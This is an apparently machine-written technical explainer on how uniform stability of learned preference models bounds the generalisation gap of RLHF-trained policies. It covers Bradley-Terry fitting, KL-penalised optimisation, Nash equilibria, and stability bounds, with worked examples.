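# Uniform stability of learned preference models, and how it bounds the generalization gap of the policy trained on them

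## Background: fitting a preference model and optimising a policy against it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Annotators see a prompt with two responses and mark the one they prefer. A developer uses many of these records to fit a preference model, a function that predicts which of two responses a person would pick. The developer then adjusts the language model until it mostly produces responses the preference model favours.

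The preference records are a finite sample, but the developer also cares about prompts and judgements outside it. One approach in learning theory is to consider how much the trained model would change if a single record were replaced. A training procedure is uniformly stable if its output changes little whichever record is replaced, and this stability limits how far performance on the sample can differ from performance on new data. In RLHF, replacing a record affects the language model through two steps, fitting the preference model and then optimising the policy against it.

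### From comparisons to scores

A comparison is one training record: a prompt x, two responses y and y′, and a label saying which of them the annotator preferred. The usual assumption about such labels is the Bradley-Terry model. Every response has a hidden score r, its reward, and

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 1/2, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. For language models, r is a neural network, often the language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes. Developers fit r by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the r that makes the recorded labels most probable. This is equivalent to minimising the sum of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all comparisons.

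If ten annotators compare two responses to a prompt, A and B, and six choose A, the likelihood peaks when the predicted probability of choosing A is 0.6. The fitted scores then satisfy r(A) − r(B) = log(6/4) ≈ 0.405. The data determine only this difference. Scores of 0.405 and 0 fit exactly as well as 100.405 and 100, because adding a constant to both leaves the difference unchanged, and the constant can vary from prompt to prompt. A refit could raise every score for one prompt by 50 without changing any prediction, so a measure of how much a preference model has changed should use predicted probabilities or score differences, not raw scores.

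Real preferences may not fit any set of scores. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the Bradley-Terry objective then selects the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true preferences on average, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Pairs that annotators rarely compared therefore have little weight, and the fitted model can be badly wrong about them.

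### The penalised objective and its solution

A policy π is the probability distribution over responses that the language model gives for a prompt. The obvious second step would be to choose the policy with the highest average reward, but that policy puts all its probability on the single top-scoring response. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse, and they point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. The standard remedy is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, the model as it stood before preference training. The developer maximises

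E_π[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

Here E_π is the average over responses y drawn from π, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average under π of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). The divergence is zero only when the two policies are identical, has no upper bound, and is not symmetric in the two policies. The number β, the KL strength, sets how much extra reward is needed to justify a given departure from π_ref.

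This problem has an exact solution:

π_r(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β).

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) contains a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula gives r(y) = β·log(π_r(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z. Putting that into the objective for an arbitrary policy q gives

E_q[r] − β·KL(q‖π_ref) = β·log Z − β·KL(q‖π_r).

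The term β·log Z does not depend on q, and the divergence on the right is nonnegative and is zero only at q = π_r, so π_r is the unique maximiser. A constant added to all the scores for a prompt cancels between the numerator and Z, so the ambiguity in the fitted scores is harmless at this step too. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to the Gibbs distribution of statistical physics and to control theory from 2005 and 2007, and remarks that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

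Suppose annotators split six to four in favour of A, and the reference policy gives A and B probability 1/2 each. The formula multiplies the reference odds of A by (6/4)^(1/β). At β = 1 the odds become 1.5 to 1, so the policy answers A with probability 0.6. At β = 0.1 they become 1.5¹⁰ to 1, or about 58 to 1, and the probability rises to 0.983. The result still depends on the reference policy, and if that policy gave A a probability of only 0.2, the two results would be 0.273 and 0.935.

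The divergence from the even reference is 0.020 at β = 1 and 0.607 at β = 0.1. Total variation distance is often more convenient because it directly bounds the difference in performance between two policies. It is the largest difference in probability that the policies give to any set of responses, or equivalently half the sum of the absolute differences in the probabilities of individual responses. Here it is 0.1 at β = 1 and 0.483 at β = 0.1. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the bound that the averages of a function under two policies differ by at most twice the function's largest absolute value times the total variation distance. For a function that stays between 0 and 1, the factor of two drops out. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most √(KL/2), which gives 0.100 and 0.551 in the example, nearly exact for the small departure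 and loose for the large one.

All this describes an ideal end point. Z is a sum over every possible response, far too many to enumerate, so developers approach π_r by reinforcement learning, sampling responses and nudging the model. They also estimate the penalty from samples, and Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, analyse the common practice of clipping extreme log ratios, which alters the objective slightly. (Direct preference optimisation, the method of Rafailov and colleagues, turns the formula round and trains the policy on comparisons with no separate reward model.)

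### Preferences without scores

Scoring responses puts them in a ranking, but a population's preferences may not form one. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three equal groups of annotators and three responses. One group prefers B to A, another prefers A to C, and the last prefers C to B. Each group is indifferent on the other two pairs. Across the population, B beats A, A beats C, and C beats B, each with probability 2/3. No scores can reproduce this cycle, even though no individual annotator's preferences are cyclic.

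*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) uses a preference model that reads two responses to a prompt together and outputs the probability that a person prefers one to the other. For each prompt, these probabilities form a matrix P, whose entry in row y and column y′ is the probability that y beats y′. One of the two must win, so every entry of P + Pᵀ is 1, and every diagonal entry of P is 1/2.

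With no scores to maximise, the objective becomes a game. Two players each choose a policy, the payoff is the probability that one player's response beats the other's, and each pays the usual β·KL penalty for leaving π_ref. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player gains by deviating. Its equation follows from the solution above. Hold the opponent's policy fixed, and the average win probability of each response against it, the vector Pπ, acts as an ordinary reward. The best reply is then proportional to π_ref·exp(Pπ/β). The game treats both players alike, so at equilibrium they use the same policy, and that policy solves

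log π = log π_ref + Pπ/β + constant.

The unknown π appears on both sides of the equation because the reward for a response depends on the opponent's response. In the two-response example, this dependence cancels. With P(A beats B) = 0.6, A's win probability is 0.1 higher than B's whatever the opponent does, so the equilibrium gives A probability σ(0.1/β): 0.525 at β = 1 and 0.731 at β = 0.1. Both are closer to 0.5 than the score-based results because the win probabilities differ by 0.1 while the scores differed by 0.405, so values of β are not directly comparable between the two set-ups.

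Munos and colleagues also claim that the Nash equilibrium is less sensitive to changes in group sizes than a policy that maximises reward without a penalty. In their three-group example, the reward-maximising policy switches from always answering A to always answering B when the group that prefers B to A grows from slightly below a third to slightly above it. The Nash equilibrium changes smoothly over the same range. With a penalty (β above zero), the score-based policy also changes smoothly, but how steeply is an open question.

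### The generalization gap and its neighbours

Let S be a sample of n comparisons, π_S the policy that the two steps produce from it, and ℓ(π, z) the loss of policy π on a comparison z. The generalization gap is the average of ℓ(π_S, z) over new comparisons minus its average over the n comparisons in S. It tends to be positive because the procedure has adapted π_S to the particular labels in S. Horwitz and colleagues use a squared loss that compares how far the policy has shifted the odds between two responses with the shift implied by the preferences. The running example uses a simpler loss, the probability that the policy gives to the response the annotator rejected.

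Now suppose that the wider population splits evenly, and that the ten annotators favoured A slightly by chance. Four quantities with similar names then have different values.

| Quantity in the example | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference model's log loss on new comparisons (0.673 on the ten in the sample) | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| Policy's loss on new comparisons minus its loss on the sample | 0.020 | 0.097 |
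| Learned reward gain minus true reward gain, on the policy's outputs | 0.041 | 0.196 |
| Shortfall from the best policy, penalty included | 0.020 | 0.061 |

The preference model's error measures only prediction, so it does not depend on β. The policy's generalization gap grows almost fivefold when β drops, even with the same preference model and data.

The excess of learned over true reward is an average over the policy's current outputs, and its definition doesn't involve the training comparisons. We measure it here as a gain over the reference policy, so that the arbitrary constant in the scores cancels. At β = 0.1, the policy improves by 0.196 under the learned scores but not at all under the population's true reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this excess by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators, so that the true reward was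 known. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold reward first rose and then fell. Tang and colleagues bound the excess by the reward model's typical error on its training distribution, multiplied by a coefficient that grows as the policy's outputs drift away from that distribution.

Adding comparisons increases the achievable true reward, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model set-up with up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of either the permitted KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Squaring the size of the dataset would therefore raise the maximum gain the data allows by a factor of about 1.4.

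The shortfall compares the trained policy with the best one available under the true reward. If the penalty counts as part of performance, the shortfall is exactly β times the divergence of the trained policy from the best one, by the identity in the proof above. In the example, the best policy is the reference itself, since neither response is better. Without the penalty, the shortfall is zero, because always answering A is as good for the population as any other policy. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) notes the same difference between the two measures for learners that improve by trial and error: an algorithm that does well with the penalty included might not be optimal without it.

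Papers use these terms inconsistently. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) define generalization error as the difference between a policy's objective on the sample and on the population, and treat it as one component of the shortfall. Their sample consists of prompts, and they take the true rewards as given. Tang and colleagues use the same phrase for the difference between the learned-reward objective on sampled prompts and the true-reward objective on the population, which includes the excess reward. A bound on one difference may not bound the other, so comparing results requires checking which difference each one limits.

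### One replaced comparison

In the example with ten annotators, replacing one record that favoured A with one that favours B changes the count from six against four to five against five. The fitted score difference falls from 0.405 to 0, and the predicted preference for A falls from 0.6 to 0.5. The score-based policy moves by 0.1 in total variation at β = 1 and by 0.483 at β = 0.1, where its probability of choosing A falls from 0.983 to 0.5. The equilibrium policies move by 0.025 and 0.231 respectively.

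How far the policy moves also depends on the starting point. If seven annotators had favoured A, changing one of those votes would still have moved the predicted preference by 0.1, but it would have moved the β = 0.1 policy by only 0.017, because the policy would still have answered A almost every time. A guarantee for every possible sample has to cover the cases where the policy moves much further. Ten records about a single prompt are also an extreme case. A real preference model shares its parameters across many prompts, so one record can shift predictions about responses that do not appear in it. The general question is how far the preference model and the resulting policy move when one of n comparisons is replaced.

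## Uniform stability and why it bounds a generalization gap

In *Stability and Generalization*, Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) introduced uniform stability and proved that it bounds the generalization gap. Their result applies to any uniformly stable learning procedure, whether it outputs a policy, a classifier or a regression line.

### The definition

Write S for a sample of n records and S′ for a neighbouring sample, one that differs from S in a single record. A procedure has uniform stability γ if

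|ℓ(π_S, z) − ℓ(π_S′, z)| ≤ γ for every S, every S′ and every test record z.

This condition is strict because it must hold for every sample, replacement and test record, including samples that would almost never occur, the most disruptive possible replacement, and the record just removed. A useful γ shrinks as n grows, so the stability of the whole procedure, from comparisons to policy, is written γₙ.

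Bousquet and Elisseeff define stability by deleting a record instead of replacing it. A replacement is a deletion followed by an addition, so the cap for replacements is at most twice the cap for deletions. Formulas in the literature often differ by this factor of two. *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2019) uses the replace-one form.

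In the ten-annotator example, changing one vote changes the loss by exactly the total variation distance between the old and new policies. That distance is at most 0.1 at β = 1 and at most 0.483 at β = 0.1, so these are the values of γ.

The definition works badly with discontinuous losses. If the loss were 1 whenever the policy's most probable answer was the rejected one, and 0 otherwise, then γ could only be 0 or 1. Bousquet and Elisseeff make this point about classifiers, and add that γ = 0 would mean the procedure always returns the same function. They replace the jump with a ramp, so that a small change in the classifier's output makes a small change in the loss. A loss built from the policy's probabilities is already smooth in this sense.

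Training also has its own randomness, such as the initial weights and the order of the batches. *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms* (Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil, 2005) extended the definitions to cover it. Feldman and Vondrák describe either averaging the loss over the random choices before comparing the two samples, or holding those choices fixed and comparing a single run on each sample. Averaging usually gives a smaller γ, but the resulting guarantee is about the average over training runs, while a developer releases the result of only one run.

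### Exchanging a training record with a fresh one

The proof that stability bounds the expected gap takes four steps. Let S = (z₁, …, zₙ) be the training sample and z′ one further record, with all n + 1 records drawn independently from the same distribution. Let Sᵢ be S with zᵢ replaced by z′.

1. The expected loss on new data is E[ℓ(π_S, z′)], because z′ played no part in training π_S.
2. The expected loss on the sample is the average over i of E[ℓ(π_S, zᵢ)]. Here the test record is one of the training records.
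3. Now exchange the names of zᵢ and z′. All n + 1 records are independent draws from one distribution, so the exchange leaves every expectation as it was. It turns S into Sᵢ and the test record into z′, which gives E[ℓ(π_S, zᵢ)] = E[ℓ(π_Sᵢ, z′)].
4. Subtracting, the expected gap equals the average over i of E[ℓ(π_S, z′) − ℓ(π_Sᵢ, z′)].

Each difference in the last line compares, on the same test record, two policies whose training samples differ in one record. By the definition of uniform stability, each difference lies between −γ and γ, so their average does too. The expected gap is therefore at most γ, with no extra constant and no assumption about how complicated the policies are. Bousquet and Elisseeff prove the identity for a single i, assuming the order of the records does not affect training. Averaging over i makes that assumption unnecessary.

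In the ten-annotator example, again with an evenly split population, the expected gap is well below γ. At β = 1, zᵢ and z′ disagree half the time, and a disagreement changes the loss by 0.1, so the expected gap is exactly 0.05, half of γ. At β = 0.1, a disagreement changes the loss much only if the other nine votes split five to four, which happens in about half of all samples. The expected gap is then 0.122, a quarter of γ.

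Step 3 requires independent records. If a software fault fills the dataset with n copies of one vote, the policy at β = 1 gives the response chosen in that vote a probability of 1. Its loss is 0 on the sample and 1/2 on new comparisons, so the gap is 1/2 however large n is, even though γ is still 1/n. The exchange fails because removing one copy leaves the others in place, while a new record has no copies in the sample. Records are also dependent, though more weakly, when one annotator supplies a large share of them or when a developer breaks a single ranking of several responses into many comparisons. Step 3 also requires the new records to come from the same distribution as the old ones. If the policy goes to users with different prompts, the argument doesn't apply to its losses on those prompts.

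Step 4 needs the same loss function on both sides. If a developer scores the policy with the learned reward on the training sample but with fresh human judgements on new data, the subtraction leaves an additional term, the expected difference between the learned score and the human score of one policy on one new record. Stability does not bound that term. The loss function may depend on the training sample, and Feldman and Vondrák state their results for any function of a sample and a test record. But γ must then account for changes in the loss function as well as in the policy, and the function must be the same for the old and new records.

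### The gap on a single sample

The expected gap is an average over datasets, but a developer has only one dataset. The average can be near zero even when the gap is large and positive on some datasets and large and negative on others. Feldman and Vondrák point out that Markov's inequality, the usual way to turn a small average into a statement about most cases, does not apply here because the gap can be negative.

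Bousquet and Elisseeff used McDiarmid's inequality. It applies to any function of n independent records if changing one record changes the function's value by at most c. The probability that such a function exceeds its expected value by t or more is at most exp(−2t²/(nc²)).

To apply it to the gap, take a loss that stays between 0 and B and replace one training record. The average loss on new data moves by at most γ. The average loss on the sample moves by at most γ through the n − 1 records that stay, and by at most B/n through the one that changes. So c = 2γ + B/n. Setting the probability equal to δ, solving for t and adding the expected gap gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

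gap ≤ γ + (2nγ + B)·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For n = 10,000, B = 1 and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.0122. If γ = 1/n, the bracketed term is 3 and the gap is at most 0.037. If γ = 0, the bound is still 0.012, which is the ordinary sampling error in estimating an average from 10,000 records.

If γ = 1/√n = 0.01, the bracket is 201 and the bound is about 2.5, which is useless for a loss that never exceeds 1. More data would not help, because 2nγ = 2√n, which cancels the √n in the denominator.

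This failure matters because standard training methods can work best at this level of stability. A procedure can always gain stability by fitting its data less closely. Feldman and Vondrák give two standard cases from convex optimisation, training with a quadratic penalty and training by gradient descent, in which the best trade-off between stability and fit has γ of order 1/√n. For both, earlier papers could state guarantees only for the average sample and listed the high-probability version as an open problem.

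### Later bounds and what they repair

The 2002 argument gives a looser bound than necessary, and *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2019) shows where the looseness arises. The paper writes the gap, up to an error of 2γ, as the average of n terms, one for each record. The term gᵢ is the policy's average loss on new data minus its loss on record i, when the policy is trained with a substitute for record i. With the other records held fixed, gᵢ averages to zero over the possible values of record i.

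Each gᵢ also depends on the other n − 1 records, which can move it by an amount of order γ√n. The n terms are nearly uncorrelated, but the older argument adds up these movements as if the terms all moved together. Changing record j moves gᵢ by at most 2γ, and changing record i moves gⱼ by at most 2γ. From this, Bousquet and colleagues deduce that the average product of gᵢ and gⱼ is at most 4γ².

The root mean square of the gap is therefore of order γ + B/√n, and with the constants in that inequality it is at most about 9.7γ + B/√n. By Chebyshev's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the gap is at most this bound divided by √δ. For B = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bounds compare as follows.

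| n | McDiarmid, γ = 1/n | McDiarmid, γ = 1/√n | Root mean square, γ = 1/√n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.037 | 2.47 | 0.48 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0037 | 2.45 | 0.048 |

At γ = 1/√n the bound in the last column is loose but below 1, and it falls as the data grow. Its weakness is the factor 1/√δ. A developer who tries 20 values of β and keeps the one that scores best on the sample needs the bound to hold for all 20 at once. The simplest way to ensure this is to divide δ by 20, which raises the bound at n = 10,000 from 0.48 to about 2.1. Feldman and Vondrák give this kind of tuning as a reason to want bounds that grow only with log(1/δ).

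Feldman and Vondrák developed their bound in two stages. The first version, in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2018), is of order √((γ + 1/n)·log(1/δ)). Their 2019 paper gives a short explanation of the √γ. Applying the McDiarmid bound to blocks of m records instead of all n gives roughly γ√m + 1/√m, which is smallest at m = 1/γ, where it equals 2√γ. At γ = 0.01 that is 0.2, before including constants and the factor for δ.

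The 2019 paper then brought the dependence on γ down from a square root to γ itself, times logarithms. Bousquet and colleagues removed one of the logarithms and shortened the proof. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most a constant times

γ·log n·log(1/δ) + B·√(log(1/δ)/n).

Their proof removes the dependence of each gᵢ on the other records in stages, by averaging over blocks of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to half the sample. Averaging over a block of m records changes gᵢ by about γ√m. Given the records outside the neighbouring block, the changes for that block's m records are independent with mean zero, so they sum to about γm, rather than the γm√m from the older argument. There are n/m such blocks, so each stage contributes about γn, and there are log₂ n stages. Dividing by n gives the γ·log n in the bound. What remains of each gᵢ depends only on its own record, and the average of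 n such independent terms is of order B/√n.

For γ = 1/√n, both parts of the new bound shrink like 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, while the old bound did not shrink at all. The improvement is only in the rate, however. With the explicit constants in the theorem of Bousquet and colleagues, the bound is roughly 50 when n = 10,000, γ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, so the cruder root-mean-square bound gives a more usable number at that size. Li and colleagues use the logarithmic bound in their analysis of RLHF, also up to an unstated constant.

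The rate can't be improved much. *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2020) proves that no general bound can be smaller than order γ + B/√n, which matches the upper bound up to logarithms. The B/√n term remains even when γ is zero. *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)* (2021) notes that, as a result, high-probability bounds on the gap stop improving once γ falls below about B/√n. With 10,000 comparisons, cutting γ from 0.0001 to zero would lower the McDiarmid bound only from 0.037 to 0.012.

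### Weaker kinds of stability

The exchange argument shows that the expected gap equals the average change in loss on a fresh record when that record replaces another in the training set. A cap on this average, known as on-average stability, is therefore enough to bound the expected gap, without a cap on the worst case. In the ten-annotator example at β = 0.1, on-average stability would give a bound of 0.122, compared with 0.483 from uniform stability.

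A small expected gap does not guarantee a small gap with high probability. For example, a procedure might memorise the whole sample when its first record has a feature found in one record in a hundred, producing a gap of 1/2, and produce no gap otherwise. The expected gap is then 0.005, but one developer in a hundred gets a gap of 1/2.

Bousquet and Elisseeff define several conditions between these two, all implied by uniform stability. Hypothesis stability averages the absolute change in loss over samples and fresh test records. Pointwise hypothesis stability also averages over samples, but measures the loss on the deleted record. Error stability caps the change in the policy's average loss for every sample, so increases on some records can offset decreases on others.

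The weaker conditions are easier to satisfy but give weaker guarantees. If deleting a record changes the loss on it by 1/n on average, their bound for n = 10,000 and B = 1 is 0.11 at δ = 0.05 and 0.81 at δ = 0.001. The McDiarmid bound with γ = 1/n goes only from 0.037 to 0.056. Kutin and Niyogi (2002) considered uniform stability too restrictive, since several natural algorithms violate it, and looked for a compromise. Their "training stability" requires only that, most of the time, changing one record has a small effect on the errors on the records in the training set. They show that this still gives good concentration of the gap. (Differential privacy goes the other way and limits the change in the whole distribution of outputs.)

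### Properties that are easy to confuse with it

Uniform convergence, the older route to generalization bounds, requires the largest gap of any model in a class to shrink as the sample grows, whereas stability is a property of the rule that picks a model. *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) constructs a problem in which uniform convergence fails but a stable rule exists. A model is a vector of length at most 1 in a space with infinitely many coordinates. Each record switches each coordinate on or off by a coin toss, and the loss is the length of the vector over the coordinates that are on, plus a penalty of λ/2 times its squared length. In any finite sample there is a coordinate that no record switched on. A vector of length 1 along that coordinate has no loss on the sample except the penalty, but its average loss on new records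 is higher by 1/2, so the largest gap in the class is at least 1/2 however large the sample is. The rule that minimises the penalised loss is still uniformly stable, and with λ = 1 its γ is at most 16/n.

A small γ is sufficient for a small generalization gap, but not necessary. Suppose a developer chooses between two policies, "always A" and "always B", by taking the one with the lower loss on the sample. With 10,000 independent comparisons, there is a 95% probability that neither policy's loss on new data exceeds its sample loss by more than 0.014, so the gap is small whichever one the developer picks. But if the votes are nearly tied, changing one vote changes which policy is chosen, and the loss on a test comparison switches between 0 and 1. Then γ = 1 and every stability bound above is useless, although the policy generalizes well.

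Uniform stability is also different from robustness to changed inputs, which concerns how a fixed trained policy responds when someone alters the prompt. Bousquet and Elisseeff note at the start of their paper that sensitivity analysis usually deals with noise in a system's inputs, whereas they study how the learned function depends on which records were in the sample. For example, a policy that ignores all data and answers A to prompts with an even number of characters and B to the rest has γ = 0, but adding one space to the prompt reverses its answer.

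A steady training curve is no evidence of stability either, because it only shows how the loss changes from step to step within a single run on a single sample. Measuring γ requires comparing the end points of separate runs on neighbouring samples. A run can settle smoothly at a policy far from the one it would have reached if a single vote had been different.

### Two extreme learners

A learner that ignores its data and always returns the same policy has γ = 0, the best possible value, and its expected gap is exactly zero. In RLHF, a very large β comes close to this because the penalty holds the policy near the reference whatever the annotators said. Suppose 90% of people prefer A and the reference policy gives A and B probability 1/2 each. The loss is 0.5 on both the sample and new comparisons, so the gap is zero, but a policy that always answered A would have a loss of 0.1. A stability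 bound limits only the difference between the two losses, so both can still be high. Feldman and Vondrák compare their result to this case, remarking that a learner with γ of order 1/√n has essentially the same guarantee as one that outputs a fixed function, which is a strong guarantee for a learner that fits its data well.

A learner that stores every comparison is at the other extreme. It gives the preferred response probability 1 on a stored prompt, and gives both responses probability 1/2 on any other prompt. If prompts never repeat, its loss is 0 on the sample and 1/2 on new comparisons, however large the sample is. The value of γ reflects this gap. If a stored comparison is replaced by the same one with the opposite label, the loss on the original comparison rises from 0 to 1, so γ = 1.

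This learner fails the uniform stability test because the test record may be the one that changed. A developer who retrained it without one record, and then tested only on fresh prompts, would see no change. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest stored record, is also stable on fresh records but not uniformly stable. Bousquet and Elisseeff quote a bound under which deleting one of 10,000 records changes the rule's error on a fresh record by at most 0.00016 on average. But when the loss is the absolute error, its uniform stability is the full range of the labels, which is the trivial value.

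Training loss is the wrong measure for such learners because it is zero by construction. Bousquet and colleagues suggest the leave-one-out loss, which tests each record on a model trained without it. For the learner that stores every comparison, this gives the correct value of 1/2. They add that proving useful stability results for realistic learners of this kind would take more work. Bousquet and Elisseeff conclude that a uniformly stable algorithm cannot simply minimise its training error and must accept some mistakes on its own sample. Neural preference models can also memorise labels, so whether they are stable depends on how developers fit them.

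## Stability of the fitting procedure: how far one comparison moves the preference model

A replaced comparison affects the policy only by way of the preference model, so the first thing to bound is how far that model moves. Let P_S(y ≻ y′) be the predicted probability that a person prefers y to y′, for a given prompt, after fitting to the sample S. The fitting stability ζ is the largest value that

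|P_S(y ≻ y′) − P_S′(y ≻ y′)|

takes over all neighbouring samples S and S′, all prompts and all pairs of responses. Horwitz and colleagues assume that such a cap exists, for win probabilities that they first adjust for risk, and their bound on the policy's generalization gap is proportional to it.

The definition covers pairs that no annotator saw, because the second step applies the preference model to whatever the policy produces. If a refit barely changes the predictions on the training pairs but changes them a lot elsewhere, ζ is large.

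A small change in predicted probability near 0 or 1 can correspond to a large change in the score difference. A prediction that falls from 0.01 to 0.001 changes by only 0.009, but the score difference behind it changes by 2.3. Both changes are worth bounding because a score-based policy depends on the score difference.

### A linear model with a penalty

Suppose the score of a response is w·φ, where φ is a vector of features describing the prompt and response, and w is the vector of weights to fit. In a language model, φ could be the output of the layers below the last one, if the developer freezes those layers and trains only the last. Let B be the greatest length of any feature vector (in the previous section B was the range of the loss). For each comparison, let d be the winner's features minus the loser's, a vector of length at most 2B. The developer minimises

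F_S(w) = (1/n)·Σ log(1 + exp(−w·dᵢ)) + (λ/2)·‖w‖²,

which is the Bradley-Terry objective, averaged over comparisons, plus a penalty on large weights. Four steps then bound the effect of one replacement.

1. The gradient of one comparison's loss is −σ(−w·d)·d. The factor σ(−w·d) lies between 0 and 1, so the gradient has length at most 2B.
2. Each comparison's loss is convex in w, and the penalty adds curvature λ in every direction. For any two weight vectors u and v, therefore, (∇F_S(u) − ∇F_S(v))·(u − v) ≥ λ‖u − v‖².
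3. Let w minimise F_S and w′ minimise F_S′, so that ∇F_S(w) = 0 and ∇F_S′(w′) = 0. The two samples share n − 1 comparisons, and the terms for these cancel in ∇F_S(w′) − ∇F_S′(w′). What remains is 1/n times the difference between two single-comparison gradients, so ∇F_S(w′) has length at most 4B/n.
4. Setting u = w′ and v = w in step 2 gives λ‖w′ − w‖² ≤ (4B/n)·‖w′ − w‖, and hence ‖w′ − w‖ ≤ 4B/(λn).

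A score difference is the product of the weights with a feature difference of length at most 2B, so it moves by at most 8B²/(λn). The function σ never has a slope above 1/4, so a predicted probability moves by at most a quarter of that:

ζ ≤ 2B²/(λn).

With B = 1, λ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, replacing one comparison changes the weights by at most 0.004, any score difference by at most 0.008 and any predicted probability by at most 0.002. These bounds hold for every dataset of that size, including maliciously labelled ones, and do not depend on the number of features.

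If only the label of a comparison changes, the two gradients in step 3 differ by exactly d, and all three caps halve. Some datasets come very close to the halved cap of 0.001. Suppose one comparison has a d of length 2 at right angles to the d of every other comparison, so that no other comparison affects the weights in that direction. The fitted model then gives the winner a probability of 0.5005, and flipping the label reduces this to 0.4995. The fit is stable here because the model has learned almost nothing from the comparison. The penalty also keeps the fitted probability of the winner down to 0.93 when all 10,000 comparisons have the same d of length 2 and the same winner.

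Even for the same model and kind of data, how fast ζ falls as n grows depends on how the developer sets the penalty λ. If λ stays fixed, ζ falls as 1/n. But a developer with more data would normally weaken the penalty to fit the data more closely. If λ falls as 1/√n, the cap becomes 2B²/√n, or 0.02 at n = 10,000 with B = 1.

The form of the penalty matters too, because step 2 relies on the curvature of the squared length. *Supervised Metric Learning with Generalization Guarantees* (2013) notes that algorithms with sparsity-inducing penalties, which push many weights to exactly zero, are not stable. The usual such penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, which has no curvature. If two features are almost identical across the training data, the penalty is the same whichever one carries the weight, and a single comparison can move the weight from one to the other. Predictions then change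 for every pair on which the two features differ.

### Pairs that annotators rarely compared

Without a penalty, the proof fails at step 2, and the conclusion can fail too. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three responses whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first with the second 1,000 times and the first with the third once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first response wins that single comparison with probability 0.73. The likelihood keeps rising as the fitted score difference grows in the winner's favor, so the best fit makes the difference infinite and the first response's predicted probability of winning exactly 1 or 0.

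Flipping that one label out of 1,001 moves the prediction from one extreme to the other, so ζ = 1. The prediction for the second response against the third also flips, even though nobody compared them, because the model gets their score difference by adding the other two score differences. If each response has its own weight, the penalised fit with λ = 0.1 would limit both changes to 0.02.

More data does not help if all of it compares the popular pair. Zhu and colleagues consider n comparisons, of which the rare pair makes up a share 1/n on average. They prove that for any n above 500, with probability at least 0.09, the fitted model's log loss on new comparisons exceeds the true model's by an arbitrarily large amount. The rare pair appears exactly once in about 37% of samples, and the worse response wins in 27% of those, which gives a probability of roughly 0.099, enough for the 0.09 bound.

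Repeated comparisons of the same pair make the prediction less sensitive to any one label. If a response wins k of m comparisons with another, the unpenalised model predicts a win probability of k/m, so flipping one label moves the prediction by 1/m. In the ten-annotator example, one changed vote moved the prediction by 0.1 and the log-odds by 0.41. Going from nine wins to ten also moves the prediction by 0.1, but the log-odds go from 2.2 to infinity.

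If a model treats every pair separately, ζ depends on the least-compared pair, not on the total number of comparisons, n. With 10,000 comparisons spread evenly over 1,000 pairs, ζ is 0.1 rather than 0.0001. Preference data for language models is usually much sparser, often with a single label per pair, which would give such a model ζ = 1. Any stability has to come from sharing weights between prompts, a penalty, or early stopping.

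Zhu and colleagues show why stopping early helps. After a single gradient step from equal scores, the difference between two responses' fitted scores is proportional to the difference in their net wins (wins minus losses). A response with one comparison has a net win count of 1 or −1, so its score hardly moves, while the score of a response with hundreds of wins moves a long way.

Their own method, iterative data smoothing, gets a similar effect over a longer run. After each pass through the data, it replaces every label with a weighted average of the old label and the model's current prediction. With suitable step sizes, the model learns the observed frequencies of common pairs before their labels have changed much, while the labels of rare pairs drift towards 1/2 before the model has learned them. The run still has to stop in time, because in their continuous-time version the process settles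 only when the model predicts 1/2 for every pair. Their theorem covers how accurately the model fits well-covered pairs, and it does not bound ζ.

### Stochastic gradient descent

Developers usually fit the preference model by stochastic gradient descent instead of computing an exact minimiser. The procedure picks a comparison at random, moves the weights a short step against the gradient of its loss, and repeats. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) bounds the stability of this process whether or not it reaches a minimum.

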